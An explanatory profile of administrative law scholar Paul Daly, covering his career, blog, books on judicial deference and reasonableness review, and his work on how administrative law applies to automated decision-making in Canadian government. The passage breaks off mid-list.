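# Paul Daly: administrative law scholar and writer on automation in government

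## Who is Paul Daly, and what has he done as a teacher, lawyer and blogger?

Paul Daly is an Irish-trained legal scholar at the University of Ottawa, where he holds a research chair in administrative law and governance. Administrative law governs how officials, agencies and tribunals may use the powers that statutes give them. Daly mainly studies how far courts should go when someone challenges a government decision. He has written about this in books, journal articles and, since 2012, his blog, *Administrative Law Matters*. He also argues cases, advises public bodies and sits part-time on a federal tribunal.

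People who follow automation in government read Daly because administrative law still applies when a public body hands work to software. In spring 2019, shortly before he took up the Ottawa chair, he said in an interview for the Law Times article *Ottawa law school to study regulation of tech companies* that one of his interests was how and when governments could use artificial intelligence in their decisions.

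### The basic terms, through one refused visa

Suppose a Canadian sponsors her husband, who lives abroad, for a permanent-resident visa. An officer refuses it because the officer does not believe the marriage is genuine. Administrative law sets the conditions under which the officer may refuse the visa. In Law Times, Daly defines administrative law as principles of legality, reasonableness and fairness, which apply to thousands of official decisions a day.

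The wife can appeal to the Immigration Appeal Division of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board. The Board is an administrative tribunal, a body outside the ordinary courts that decides disputes or claims under a statute. If she loses there, she can ask the Federal Court for permission to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, fair and reasonable.

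Deference means that a court gives weight to an official's decision instead of deciding the matter afresh. In Canada, it usually takes the form of reasonableness review, in which the judge asks whether the tribunal's reasons justify the refusal. A judge who would have believed the couple may therefore have to let the refusal stand. But if the tribunal ignored important evidence that the couple lived together, the judge would normally set the refusal aside and send the case back.

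Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about individuals. For example, a program might sort the husband's application into a high-risk pile before any officer opened it. That is a practical problem for the couple because in reasonableness review a judge examines the reasons for a decision, and a risk score may come without reasons that the couple or the judge can read.

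### Education and academic posts

Daly took his first law degree, a BCL, at University College Cork from 2002 to 2005, then an LLM (a master's degree) by thesis there in 2005–06. His thesis was on the limits of the Irish High Court's power of judicial review. He took a second LLM at the University of Pennsylvania in 2006–07 as a Fulbright scholar. According to the education page of Administrative Law Matters, he came first in his class for both the BCL and the Pennsylvania LLM.

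From 2007 to 2010 he wrote a doctorate at Queens' College, Cambridge, under John Allison. In it he compared Canada, England and the United States, and examined why, when and how courts should defer to administrative decision-makers. He spent the last of those years as a visiting researcher at Harvard Law School, supervised by Adrian Vermeule, an American scholar known for arguing that courts should leave a great deal to agencies. Daly's first book, published in 2012, was also about deference.

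Early in his career, Daly worked in Canada, at the University of Ottawa and at Lerners LLP, a Toronto law firm. He then joined the law faculty of the Université de Montréal. He was there by December 2012, when he wrote on his blog that term had just ended in Montréal, and was still an assistant professor at the end of 2014. He later became associate dean and associate professor.

Daly then moved to Cambridge. In *New Job*, a post from May 2019, he looked back on three happy years there, which puts his arrival in 2016. He was University Senior Lecturer in Public Law and the Derek Bowett Fellow in Law at Queens' College, his old college. On the college's website, he said he taught administrative law and torts, the law on harm that one person causes another, for the college.

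He returned to Ottawa on July 1, 2019 to hold the research chair. The university has since renewed his initial five-year term for another five years, which would take him to 2029. University of Ottawa's *Paul Daly* gives his academic rank as associate professor in the Common Law Section of the Faculty of Law, and also lists him as a faculty member of the university's Centre for Law, Technology and Society. He spent the 2023–24 academic year as scholar in residence at the Law Reform Commission of Ireland.

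Daly also works on subjects other than automation. For the second term of his chair, he plans a historical study of the Canadian administrative state, going back to the workings of colonial government, according to the University of Ottawa's *Professor Paul Daly is shaping the evolution of administrative law*.

### Counsel, adviser and tribunal member

Daly belongs to the Law Society of Ontario and the New York bar and has appeared as counsel in both English and French, according to OpenUM's *Site de Paul Daly* in 2022. According to a biography on Administrative Law Matters from the same year, he has acted as counsel in the Supreme Court of Canada, the Federal Court of Appeal and the appeal courts of Ontario and Saskatchewan, among other places. His clients at that point included Bell Canada, the railway CN, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the Immigration and Refugee Board and the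 Attorney General of Canada.

In January 2026 Daly and Sujit Choudhry opposed the Attorney General of Canada in an appeal to the Supreme Court. They acted for Democracy Watch, a non-profit group that campaigns for government accountability. The group wanted a court to review a 2021 report by the federal Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner. The commissioner had concluded that Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, broke no conflict-of-interest rules when he took part in funding decisions involving WE Charity, which he and his then wife had ties to. The Federal Court of Appeal had dismissed the group's application without considering whether the report was lawful, because section 66 of the Conflict of Interest Act barred judicial review of the commissioner's conclusions on fact and law.

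Lawyers call a provision like section 66 a privative clause. In 1981, the Supreme Court held in *Crevier* that such a clause could not stop courts from reviewing a body's jurisdiction, meaning whether it had power over the matter at all, but that a well-drafted clause could block review of other legal questions. In 2019, the Court rebuilt the general framework for judicial review in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* and stopped treating jurisdiction as a separate category, which left the status of privative clauses unclear. The issue had broad enough consequences to draw fifteen interveners to *Democracy Watch v. Attorney General of Canada*, four of them provincial attorneys general. The Supreme Court's docket shows a hearing spread over two days.

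On July 30, 2026, all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Democracy Watch. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2026), they held that the Constitution guarantees review of whether public authorities have acted lawfully, and that Parliament cannot take that role away from the courts. Section 66 is of no force to the extent that it would do so. The Court sent the case back to the Federal Court of Appeal to decide whether the commissioner's report was lawful.

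Daly told Mach (2026), in *Landmark SCC ruling says Parliament can't use privative clauses*, that anyone whose rights or interests are affected by a government decision can now challenge it in court. That is a little broader than the judgment, in which Chief Justice Wagner accepted that courts may decline a case where another process can adequately deal with the complaint, though he found none here. Daly was describing his own victory, but Jeremy Opolsky, who acted for an intervener from Daly's faculty, also told Mach that the decision was among the Court's most important in administrative law since *Vavilov*. The dispute did not involve software, but a guarantee that covers public authorities in general would presumably cover an agency that decides benefit claims by computer as well as an ethics commissioner.

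Daly also makes the kind of decisions that courts review, as a part-time review officer on the Environmental Protection Tribunal of Canada. He began on September 1, 2019, and, according to the tribunal's *Who we are*, was most recently reappointed in September 2025, for three years. Review officers are independent adjudicators who hear challenges to compliance orders that federal officials issue under environmental statutes, such as orders to stop a suspected illegal activity at once. They also review fines. One of Daly's cases, *BGIS O&M Solutions Inc. v. Canada (Environment and Climate Change)*, concerned a penalty over records of a leak of halocarbons, a family of chemicals common in cooling and fire-suppression equipment. He opens his decision by asking whether there was a leak on May 22, 2019.

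Other tribunals come to him for advice and training. In February 2025 he and Justice David Stratas of the Federal Court of Appeal gave a webinar on recent judicial review cases for the Council of Canadian Administrative Tribunals. The handout, *Update on Administrative Law With live resources* (Stratas and Daly, 2025), gave the tribunal members who attended links to the judgments alongside links to Daly's blog posts about them.

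### The blog

Daly started his blog, *Administrative Law Matters*, in May 2012 and had written 100 posts by the end of that year. In June 2014 he moved it from Google's Blogger service to its own website. Its main subject has always been judicial review in common law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's. In a typical post, he takes a judgment a few days old, explains what was at stake, and says where he thinks the court went right or wrong.

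A blog post from December 2012 shows his method. Sean Rehaag, a legal academic, had analysed refugee decisions from 2011 and found that grant rates varied widely between members of the Immigration and Refugee Board. One member had granted none of the 127 claims he decided, while another had granted 98% of 799. A couple whose claim had failed before a member with a grant rate of 1.9% went to the Federal Court, arguing that the figures alone would lead a fair-minded observer to suspect bias. Justice Zinn disagreed, holding that an informed observer would also want to know whether the Board assigned cases at random, whether anyone could correct for non-random assignment, and whether judges overturned this member unusually often.

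In his commentary on Administrative Law Matters (2012), Daly pointed out that the judge had ruled out only raw statistics, and wondered whether a future claimant would hire an expert to run a regression analysis. He also thought there might be better test cases, since almost any member would have refused the claim on these facts. He mentioned an Irish case that had raised the same argument but settled, and asked readers to write in if they knew of a case where it had succeeded. People trying to challenge an automated system also face the question of what a pattern across many decisions can prove about a single one.

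Daly also blogs about subjects other than cases. In May 2012 he discussed a paper by Arden Rowell, an American law professor, on how regulators should weigh costs against benefits that are hard to price, such as saving children's lives. Rowell proposed putting at least a partial dollar value on everything. Daly saw the gain in openness but had "a nagging feeling" that the numbers might hide the moral judgments regulators still had to make. He is also willing to disagree with judges on live political controversies. When an Ontario judge removed Toronto's mayor, Rob Ford, from office that November, Daly called the judge's approach respectable but argued that it was mistaken.

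In the autumn of 2013, Daly decided to write an article on unreasonable interpretations of law, and he began by posting fragments of the argument and answering comments. In *Presenting Legal Academia 2.0*, he explained that this helped him find out early whether an idea had strayed too far from safe ground, though it meant occasionally retreating from a position. In a short paper, *Legal Academia 2.0* (2015), he argued that bloggers can also comment while judges are still considering an issue, whereas journal articles go through slow editorial review and usually appear after the courts have decided it. He cited the litigation over the US health care law known as Obamacare and the Supreme Court of Canada's 2014 ruling on the appointment of Marc Nadon to its own bench, and argued that blogs and social media had greatly influenced both outcomes. That influence is hard to prove, and two unusually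 public cases are weak evidence about the refugee and benefit claims that fill most of administrative law.

The blog was a runner-up in its first year at the Clawbies, the Canadian law blog awards, and won the prize for best law professor blog in 2014. The following year it won the top prize, the Fodden Award for best Canadian law blog, as Daly reported in *Happy New Year!* (2016) and ABlawg (2016), the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, confirmed. The judges compared it to a master's-level course and remarked that Daly alone was posting as often as many group blogs.

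In February 2018 Daly published a series of guest posts on his blog, *Administrative Law Matters*, to mark the tenth anniversary of *Dunsmuir v. New Brunswick*. In that case, about a dismissed public employee, the Supreme Court had tried to simplify the rules on how closely courts should examine official decisions. Léonid Sirota, another legal academic and blogger, suggested the series. Contributors included practising lawyers, Canadian professors, and scholars from Australia and New Zealand. Clarence Bennett, a New Brunswick lawyer, noted that other decisions had cited *Dunsmuir* almost fifteen thousand times, although the case arguably should never have involved an administrative decision. Joseph Robertson, a retired appeal judge, wrote about "disguised correctness review", in which courts say they are deferring to a decision but then decide the question afresh. Daly and Sirota also edited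 a special issue of the *Canadian Journal of Administrative Law & Practice* on the anniversary.

*Vavilov* replaced the *Dunsmuir* framework in December 2019. The University of Ottawa gives Daly some of the credit, saying that he had brought scholars, lawyers and judges together to criticise the old law and that the Court cited his work. But the university is his employer, and the list of participants is evidence that many others were also unhappy with *Dunsmuir*. It seems fairer to credit him with giving its critics a forum.

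He has kept the blog going since. In September 2025, for instance, he explained how two appeal courts had applied *Vavilov*, one of them in an ostrich farm's case against the Canadian Food Inspection Agency. More recent posts discuss courts and AI.

Judges have cited Daly often, though exactly how often is hard to check. According to his *Bio* on Administrative Law Matters, which he updated in April 2026, courts in Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand and Israel have cited his scholarship over 200 times. The 2022 biography put the number at more than 100. Both totals combine the blog with his books and articles, so readers can't tell from them how often judges have relied on a post.

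The 2022 biography on Administrative Law Matters also describes the blog as the first that the Supreme Court of Canada cited, and Emond's *Paul Daly*, an author page by one of his publishers, repeats this. Neither names the judgment, so the claim rests on Daly's word. If it is right, the Court cited Daly's blog before October 11, 2018. The University of Calgary's *ABlawg cited by SCC in recent decision* (2018) reports that on that day the Court cited another blog, ABlawg, for the first time, for a post on whether governments must consult Indigenous peoples when they make legislation.

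## What do his books argue?

Daly has written three monographs about how courts review official decisions. In the first, published in 2012, he asked when judges should leave a decision to the agency that made it. In the second, from 2021, he looked for the values that underlie the law of judicial review in five countries. In the third, from 2023, he tried to explain why Canadian law on judicial review had become so confused and whether the Supreme Court had fixed the problem.

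### *A Theory of Deference in Administrative Law* (2012)

Legislatures hand power to agencies because they cannot settle every detail in a statute and because agencies can hire experts. Judges have less expertise and stand outside politics, but they still have to keep agencies within the law. In *A Theory of Deference in Administrative Law*, Daly tries to divide the work between courts and agencies by working out why, how and when courts should defer. He draws on Canadian, English and American cases and confines himself to powers that come from statutes. He leaves out procedural fairness (whether officials gave someone a proper chance to be heard) because common law courts keep the final say over it.

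Daly starts by separating two things that lawyers call deference. In epistemic deference, a judge gives weight to someone else's view but still reaches her own conclusion. In doctrinal deference, the law gives someone else the authority to decide, and the judge must accept the decision as long as it stays within a limit such as reasonableness. His more recent *Why is Administrative Law so Complicated?* describes the contrast as one between "weight" and "space".

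He illustrates both kinds of deference with *Morse v. Frederick*, a 2007 decision of the US Supreme Court. In 2002 a high school student in Juneau, Alaska, unfurled a banner reading "Bong Hits 4 Jesus" as the Olympic torch went by. The principal suspended him under a policy against promoting illegal drugs, and he sued her for violating his freedom of speech. Chief Justice Roberts held that a principal may punish speech that can reasonably be viewed as promoting illegal drug use. This rule is doctrinal deference because it leaves principals room to make judgments that a court would not make. In deciding whether the banner fit that description, Roberts gave weight to the principal's reading of it, which is epistemic deference. Daly's book is mostly about the doctrinal kind.

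Daly bases judicial deference to agencies on legislative intent. A legislature that gives a power to an agency has chosen the agency, rather than a court, to exercise it, and the broader the power, the more restraint judges owe. The statute may also show why the legislature made that choice. Daly lists four possible reasons, which he calls practical justifications: the agency's expertise, the complexity of the problem, the agency's democratic legitimacy, and the procedural legitimacy it earns by involving the people affected. Because these reasons vary from one statute to the next, the amount of deference should vary too. The argument is weakest when a statute has little wording to interpret. Daly replies that judges can still probe the limited wording for clues, but a judge with few clues can easily find the intent she was hoping for.

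Daly proposes three standards of review to govern how courts defer. Under correctness, the court may substitute its own answer. Under unreasonableness it must defer, and under manifest unreasonableness it must defer a great deal. This went against the trend in Canada, where the Supreme Court had cut its own three standards to two in *Dunsmuir* four years earlier.

He also wanted judges to be able to support a finding of unreasonableness by pointing to specific signs, or "indicia". Daly names four: illogicality, disproportionality, inconsistency with the statute, and an unexplained change in policy. If a licensing board refused a taxi licence over one old parking fine, after years of licensing drivers with worse records, a court could point to both disproportionality and an unexplained change in policy. The board would then bear what Daly calls a burden of justification, and would need cogent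 reasons and sufficient evidence to meet it.

Daly argues that courts should defer to officials almost whenever someone challenges a statutory power. Courts had long used concepts such as "jurisdiction" and "error of law" to identify questions they would decide for themselves. He argues that these concepts can frustrate the legislature's intent, and that judges should ask whether a decision was unreasonable unless the statute indicates that they should ask whether it was correct. He makes an exception for fundamental rights, where he thinks courts should decide whether the official was correct while still giving some weight to the official's view.

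### *Understanding Administrative Law in the Common Law World* (2021)

In his second book, Daly turns from deference to judicial review as a whole. It includes rules on bias, hearings, reasons and remedies, which judges developed case by case and which can look like a heap of unrelated doctrines. Daly's own image, which Slaw's *Toward a Unified Theory of Administrative Law?* quotes, is of "barnacles on the hull of a shipwreck". *Understanding Administrative Law in the Common Law World* (2021) covers Australia, Canada, England, Ireland and New Zealand, and in it he argues that four values give the heap a structure:

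- Individual self-realisation is people's ability to plan their own affairs while officials treat them with respect.
- Good administration means that agencies can pursue their objectives effectively and at reasonable cost.
- Electoral legitimacy is the claim to respect that politicians have because voters chose them.
- Decisional autonomy means that courts, agencies and other bodies each have room to do their own job.

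The duty to give reasons shows how the values work together. Common law courts do not require officials to explain every decision. In a 2022 reply to a symposium on the book, Daly attributes this to good administration, since a general duty would "gum up the works". The exceptions reflect the other values. Officials must give reasons in important matters, out of concern for individual self-realisation. They must also do so where a statutory right of appeal would mean little without reasons, which reflects electoral legitimacy because elected representatives created that right. Finally, they must give reasons where a court could not otherwise check that a decision was lawful. This reflects decisional autonomy, because the court has its own job to do.

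A city may not have to explain why it turned down a request to book a picnic site. An officer who refuses a visa to someone's husband must explain the decision because of what is at stake for the couple, and the wife's right of appeal is a further reason to give her an explanation.

Daly writes that a rule "can be understood to" reflect a value, a phrase he uses more than 300 times by his own count. He is trying to make sense of the rules, not to show that judges had these values in mind. A judge may simply have wanted to do justice between the parties, or to stop a flood of litigation. Edelman and Connolly (2022), a judge of the High Court of Australia and his associate, call the method Dworkinian in their review, *Understanding Administrative Law in the Common Law World*. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, held that a good interpretation of the law must fit past decisions and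 justify them morally. Daly tests his interpretation for fit, transparency, coherence and morality, and concludes that it does very well. He thinks this also helps to answer critics who accuse judges of straying into politics as they expanded judicial review.

The framework grew out of conference papers that Daly gave in 2014 and 2016. In a draft of the earlier paper, posted on his blog, he explained that the values resemble Dworkin's "principles" in that their weight varies from case to case. *Administrative Law* (2016), the published essay, gives a different list from the book's: the rule of law, good administration, democracy and the separation of powers. Three of those are familiar constitutional principles, and the book's labels are more specific about what a court might be protecting.

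The values often conflict. If individual self-realisation always took priority, everyone would be entitled to something like a trial over even the smallest matter, and agencies would be unable to function. Courts therefore require only "some kind of hearing", which Daly interprets as a balance between these values.

Daly spends a chapter on a harder case, legitimate expectations, where a public body has led someone to expect one thing and then wants to do another. Individual self-realisation and good administration favour holding the body to its word, while electoral legitimacy and decisional autonomy favour letting it change its mind. Daly argues that no value should trump the others and that judges should give each as much effect as they can without depriving the others of effect.

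Edelman and Connolly call the book a huge step forward, but say the real difficulty is working out which value should give way. Their example is *Hossain*, an Australian case Edelman helped decide, about whether a court should set aside a decision because of a legal error that made no difference to the result. Efficiency favours leaving the decision alone, while respect for the person's dignity may favour making the official start again. The High Court held that an error would usually have to be material, but gave little guidance on how to weigh the two values. In a later case it placed the burden of proving materiality on the applicant, which the reviewers think may have been a mistake. They find support in Daly's book, which treats relief for the applicant as the general starting point even if the breach might not have affected the outcome.

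Alison Young, a contributor to the symposium, similarly wondered whether the lack of a single theory for balancing the values was a strength or a weakness, as Daly (2022) reported in *Symposium on Understanding Administrative Law in the Common Law World*. Jason Varuhas also doubted how useful the framework would be in practice. Daly replied that the values guide judges but do not dictate results, that precedent and constitutional provisions matter too, and that his chapter on legitimate expectations resolves three difficult issues. That is a fair account of what he promised, but it concedes much of the point, because two judges could accept all four values and still disagree about *Hossain*.

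Mary Liston and Cora Chan objected that Daly's interpretation was thin. He agreed and said this was deliberate. He compared a strong claim, that red is the best colour, with a weaker one, that red is a very nice colour because it is bold. He makes only the weaker kind of claim for his values, and thinks a modest account is more likely to fit the cases in several countries. Chan also found that the book helped her see how much Hong Kong's administrative law shares with that of liberal democracies.

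Varuhas also questioned whether the book matches how Australian lawyers understand their law, since they tend to find the limits on official power in the statute that grants it. Some evidence supports Daly. Edelman and Connolly argue that common law values help explain what Parliament implicitly intended, so the two approaches may not conflict. Stephen Gageler, another High Court judge, aimed to describe the values that influence judges in this field in *Administrative law within the common law tradition* (2023).

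Other critics point to what the book leaves out. Slaw's reviewer pointed out that unions and Indigenous communities also have an interest in respectful treatment, which a value framed around the individual can miss. Bernstein (2024), in *Review of Paul Daly, Understanding Administrative Law in the Common Law World*, observes that the book mostly covers how courts review agencies' decisions about individuals, not how agencies make regulations or govern themselves. Daly had already accepted much of this in 2022, when he told another group of commentators that he had chosen to focus on courts and that the result "does not shed much light" for citizens trying to get what officials owe them.

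### *A Culture of Justification* (2023)

Daly's third book, *A Culture of Justification* (2023), is mainly about one Canadian case, *Vavilov*. Daly asks why Canadian administrative law was so uncertain for so long and whether *Vavilov* offers a way out. He goes back to the English origins of judicial review, works through the failed reforms, and concludes that *Vavilov* "might very well succeed". The book won second prize in the 2025 Walter Owen Book Prize competition, according to the University of Ottawa.

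Daly attributes the confusion partly to three disagreements among judges about the administrative state itself. Some judges were comfortable deferring to officials, while others were hostile to it. Some liked fixed categories, while others preferred to look at the details of each case. And some deferred because a statute required it, while others wanted evidence that the official knew the subject. New tests did not remove these differences, and the law swung back and forth.

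Canadian courts first developed deference to protect expert labour boards from judges who seemed hostile to unions. Some progressives lost enthusiasm for it after the courts extended it to officials with less expertise, in areas such as prisons and immigration where the stakes for individuals were higher.

In *Dunsmuir* (2008), the Supreme Court tried to settle matters by holding that a reasonable decision must fall within a range of acceptable outcomes, and that the reasoning must show "justification, transparency and intelligibility". In *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Contemporary Administrative Law*, Daly (2021) describes how quickly the second requirement weakened. By 2013 it was enough that a judge could understand the reasoning. If the outcome looked acceptable, judges were to consider reasons that the official could have given but had not.

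Daly's main example is *Tran*, a 2015 decision of the Federal Court of Appeal. Mr. Tran, a long-time permanent resident, had helped grow marijuana and received a 12-month conditional sentence, which an offender serves in the community. A non-citizen can lose the right to stay in Canada for an offence with a maximum sentence of at least ten years, or for one that leads to more than six months' imprisonment. The maximum for Tran's offence was seven years when he committed it but fourteen by the time he was convicted. The questions were which maximum applied and whether a conditional sentence counted as "imprisonment".

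The official who sent Tran's case to a hearing had not analysed the statute in any depth. Justice Gauthier upheld the decision anyway, with what Daly calls "evident distaste", because the Supreme Court's cases seemed to require it. She accepted that another official could reasonably read the same words the other way, so a person's right to remain might depend on which official handled the case. The Supreme Court later ruled for Tran without addressing that problem.

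*Vavilov* followed in December 2019. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his certificate, relying on an exception for children whose parents represent or work for a foreign government. All nine judges found this unreasonable because the officials had not dealt with strong indications that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity. Seven also used the case to rewrite the general law.

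They made reasonableness review the presumption in every case and listed the exceptions. Courts apply a different standard if the legislature has prescribed one. If a statute provides for an appeal to a court, the judge decides questions of law afresh and corrects findings of fact only for a "palpable and overriding error". Courts also apply the correctness standard to constitutional questions, general questions of central importance to the legal system, and disputes over the boundary between agencies' jurisdictions. In 2022 the Court extended correctness review to questions that a statute lets both courts and an agency decide at first instance.

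The majority also changed how judges carry out reasonableness review. Under *Dunsmuir*, judges had tended to start from the outcome and look back at the reasons. Now they start with the reasons and ask whether these justify the outcome. Daly finds four strands in the new approach. Officials must reason their way to a decision, they must respond to people's main points, they must demonstrate their expertise instead of having judges assume it, and what counts as reasonable depends on the context. In *Divided by a Common Concept?*, Daly explains to American readers that a decision must be more than justifiable and "must actually be justified." Government lawyers generally can't rescue a poor decision by supplying better reasons in court.

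In his 2021 article, Daly wrote that there was "absolutely no chance" of a court deciding *Tran* the same way after *Vavilov*. A case decided soon afterwards gives good evidence for this. Justice Gauthier set aside a decision that had failed to engage with the applicant's central arguments, and remarked that she would have upheld it under the old law. Daly expects the change to last because officials now produce far more written reasons than they used to, and judges who can see flaws will want to correct them. He expected the hardest test to come from bodies such as labour arbitrators, who write briefly for a small circle of specialists and are used to having courts trust them.

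Others thought the Court had gone too far. The two judges who disagreed with the majority's framework called its reasons "an encomium for correctness and a eulogy for deference". They objected in particular to the new treatment of appeals, where an agency's expertise no longer affects the standard of review. Cristie Ford, Mary Liston and Alexandra Flynn made similar criticisms in guest posts on Daly's blog. Léonid Sirota and Mancini (2020), in *Against Administrative Supremacy*, replied that such criticism reflected an uncritical embrace of the administrative state. Daly replied to the two judges that expertise would still affect appeals indirectly, because judges have to decide whether an issue is purely legal and will often find an expert agency's reading of its own statute persuasive.

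It is unclear how much Daly influenced *Vavilov*. His university says he did, and there is some evidence that judges had heard his views. His list of *Speaking engagements* includes a talk called "Towards Coherence in Canadian Administrative Law?", given at seminars for the Federal Court and the Federal Court of Appeal in 2015, and a June 2018 talk to a judicial seminar on what should come after *Dunsmuir*. However, the majority did not adopt the scheme in his first book. It kept a single standard of reasonableness, where he had wanted two degrees of unreasonableness, and it used fixed categories for exceptions, where he had wanted judges to study each statute. The closest match is the burden of justification, but other scholars had been urging something similar since the 1990s.

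### Justification, transparency and intelligibility

The phrase "culture of justification" comes from Etienne Mureinik, a South African scholar. In 1994, as his country was leaving apartheid, he described a culture "in which every exercise of power is expected to be justified". He contrasted it with a culture of authority, in which people must accept a decision because of who made it. The idea connects Daly's three books. In the 2012 book, he argued that agencies should answer signs of unreasonableness with reasons and evidence. In the 2021 book, he explained when the law obliges officials to give reasons. By the 2023 book, he could draw on a Supreme Court judgment that put reasons at the centre of judicial review.

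In *Vavilov* the majority revived the three words from *Dunsmuir* and added that officials must justify their decisions "not in the abstract, but to the individuals subject to" them. In the visa example, the refusal is intelligible if the wife can follow its reasoning, transparent if the officer's letter gives the real grounds, and justified if the law and the evidence support those grounds. Stock phrases are not enough. In *Osun*, another immigration case, the Federal Court found it insufficient that an official claimed to have given a piece of evidence "careful consideration" without saying what he or she concluded from it.

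Daly defends the standard because he thinks it respects the dignity of the people officials have power over. He also sees it as democratic, because people can argue about what a statute means and the agency has to answer them, while an agency that reasons well can reach conclusions a judge would not have.

Daly admits that the standard has a limited reach. Many front-line decisions never come before a judge, and he concedes that those who promote a culture of justification are dealing with only "the tip of the iceberg". Jennifer Raso, who studied Ontario's welfare programme, found that officials sometimes write reasons for internal purposes and not for the person affected, so a judge may treat an office memo as an explanation.

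## How did he come to write about automation in government?

Daly's list of speaking engagements includes no talk on automated decisions before April 2019. Over the next eighteen months he spoke about them in Leeds and Oxford and to the judges of two Canadian courts, and he won a federal grant to study them. When he took up the subject, he already believed that human officials owe reasons to the people they have power over.

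### From Leeds to a federal grant

On April 4, 2019, Daly presented a work in progress at the annual conference of the Socio-Legal Studies Association in Leeds. The same day, he explained his interest in automation in government on his blog, in *Big Data in Public Administration*. He called it "artificial administration", meaning the replacement or displacement of human officials by automated procedures, especially those that find patterns in large data sets and apply them to new cases. Two more posts in the series on Administrative Law Matters (2019) dealt with criminal sentencing and with Robo-debt, the Australian government's scheme for automating the recovery of welfare overpayments.

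He gave a talk called "A Clash of Norms" at Oxford on June 3. On September 26, by then in his Ottawa post, he spoke at the Federal Court's annual education seminar in Kingston, Ontario. In November he posted a paper, *Artificial Administration: Administrative Law in the Age of Machines*, on SSRN, an online archive of research. The Supreme Court decided *Vavilov* a month later, so *Dunsmuir* was still the law when Daly first argued that software should meet the standard of justification, transparency and intelligibility.

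That autumn he also applied for a grant from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a federal funding body. In July 2020 he announced that he had won it, and he published the project description, also titled *Artificial Administration*, on his blog. When it announced the grant, the University of Ottawa credited his legal expertise and his "experience as a data-analytics entrepreneur".

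Daly explained that public law scholars had "an urgent duty" to join the debate because departments were already using these tools. The tax agency was predicting which taxpayers would fail to comply, and the benefits department was scoring overpayment cases for risk. The Supreme Court had already dealt with related tools in prisons. A 2005 case involved a computerised tool used to move prisoners from minimum to medium security. In a 2018 case, the prison service had assessed an Indigenous man's risk with tools based on offenders in general.

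The project's central question was when officials may properly rely on machines to make, or help make, decisions that affect Canadians. Daly recruited Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Jennifer Cobbe, a digital humanities scholar at Cambridge, as collaborators. He had planned to file access-to-information requests, but by July 2020 he thought he would not need them because many officials were happy to talk. He promised scholarly publications and a plain-language report, in English and French, with a set of principles for artificial administration in Canada.

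### The argument of 2019

Daly began by conceding that software can make decisions cheaper and reduce the influence of officials' cognitive biases. Governments had also used it for years. A British statute of 1998 let computers make social security decisions as long as an official was responsible for the computer. Primary schools in Cambridge allocated places by algorithm without controversy. One school took children in care first, then local children with a sibling at the school, then other local children, and broke ties by distance from home. Parents could read these criteria to see why their child had not been given a place.

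With machine learning there may be no list to read, because the software derives its own patterns from past examples. Daly borrows an explanation of why such software is opaque from Paul Dourish, who studies the social side of computing. The company that built the system may protect it as a trade secret. If the company does disclose it, few people have the skill to understand it. Even an expert may be unable to say what the system has learned, because it has only picked up resemblances among millions of examples, and nobody can put those resemblances into words. A government can deal with trade secrets in its contracts and can hire people with scarce skills, but neither step would help when even experts cannot explain what the system has learned.

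Leaving an official in charge may not help much either. Daly points to automation bias, people's tendency to follow a computer's recommendation instead of exercising their own judgment. In the visa example, an officer who sees that software has marked the husband's file as high-risk may look less hard for evidence that the marriage is genuine. Daly also worried that experts in machine learning would become a caste beyond the reach of elected politicians. Parliamentary procedure is complicated too, but he thought an outsider could master it by studying Erskine May, the standard guide.

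Daly stressed the conflict between correlation and causation most. Software might find that applications with certain features were usually refused, and the pattern might predict future refusals well. But an officer who refuses the husband's visa has to explain what about this couple casts doubt on the marriage. Daly contrasted lawyers, who want that kind of explanation, with technologists who thought that enough data made theories of human behaviour unnecessary. The contrast is a little too simple, since officers also rely on correlations when they treat a short courtship as a warning sign, but the wife can at least dispute that sign, and the officer has to answer her.

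Daly guessed that the two sides would "bend rather than break". In the November paper he proposed that designers build the standards of public law into their systems from the start, which would make the systems much easier for governments to adopt. His grant proposal adds that people are more likely to trust a system that respects these standards, which have developed over many decades, and that decisions that ignore administrative law are unlawful. A department can hardly ignore the second reason. But some models can't be explained, whatever their designers intend, so in some cases designers would have to use a simpler model or keep the software away from decisions that require reasons.

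Daly, Tomlinson and Raso (2023), in *Administrative Law in the Digital World*, compared the spread of digital technology to the growth of the welfare state. They argued that administrative lawyers must learn the language of technologists, and how front-line staff use digital systems, if they want any influence over those systems.

### Fettering

When a statute gives an official discretion, the official may adopt a policy for using it but must still listen to someone who asks for an exception. An official who refuses to listen "fetters" the discretion. In the grant proposal, Daly uses this rule to show how existing law might limit new software.

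Suppose an agency has the power to waive benefit debts. After thousands of cases, its officials adopt a guideline of never waiving a debt below $1,000. The guideline saves time and treats like cases alike, and a computer could easily apply it. Daly accepts that software could play a large role here, perhaps with no human involved in routine cases. Then a woman who owes $800 asks for an exception because she is living in a shelter. She knows the guideline, so she can argue that it assumes small debts are easy to repay and that hers is not.

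Now suppose the agency replaces the guideline with a model that scores debtors based on past cases, and she gets a bad score. She does not know which facts produced it, and the official across the desk may not know either. Her stay in the shelter may have counted for her, against her or not at all, so she cannot tell what to correct or add.

Daly concludes that the woman must be able to understand the technology, and that the official must understand it and have the expertise and authority to modify it if necessary. Few front-line officials could alter a statistical model. An agency might satisfy the rule more easily by letting officials disregard the score and decide the case afresh, but automation bias could make them reluctant to. In *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, McCann (2023) shares the concern about fettering and argues that an algorithm has no discretion of its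 own but can reduce the discretion of the people around it.

Daly also worried about the kind of decisions that software encourages. He drew on Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar who studied disability claims and described three models of administrative justice. In the first, officials gather information and process claims at reasonable cost. In the second, professionals such as doctors or social workers apply their own judgment, and in the third, an independent adjudicator hears the case. Daly thought automation tends to push decisions towards the first model, including some that need a professional or an independent adjudicator.

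### What federal departments were using

Daly's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Use in the Government of Canada* (2023) is now a historical record, but it was an early attempt to find out what departments were doing. He used the algorithmic impact assessments that departments had published and searches of their websites from 2021. He concentrated on systems that deal with the public, because internal ones were harder to find, and he described his map as partial. He found seven uses:

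- making public services easier to use, as with a website that sends access-to-information requests to the right institution out of more than 240
- modelling natural and human activity, for example by mapping crops from satellite images
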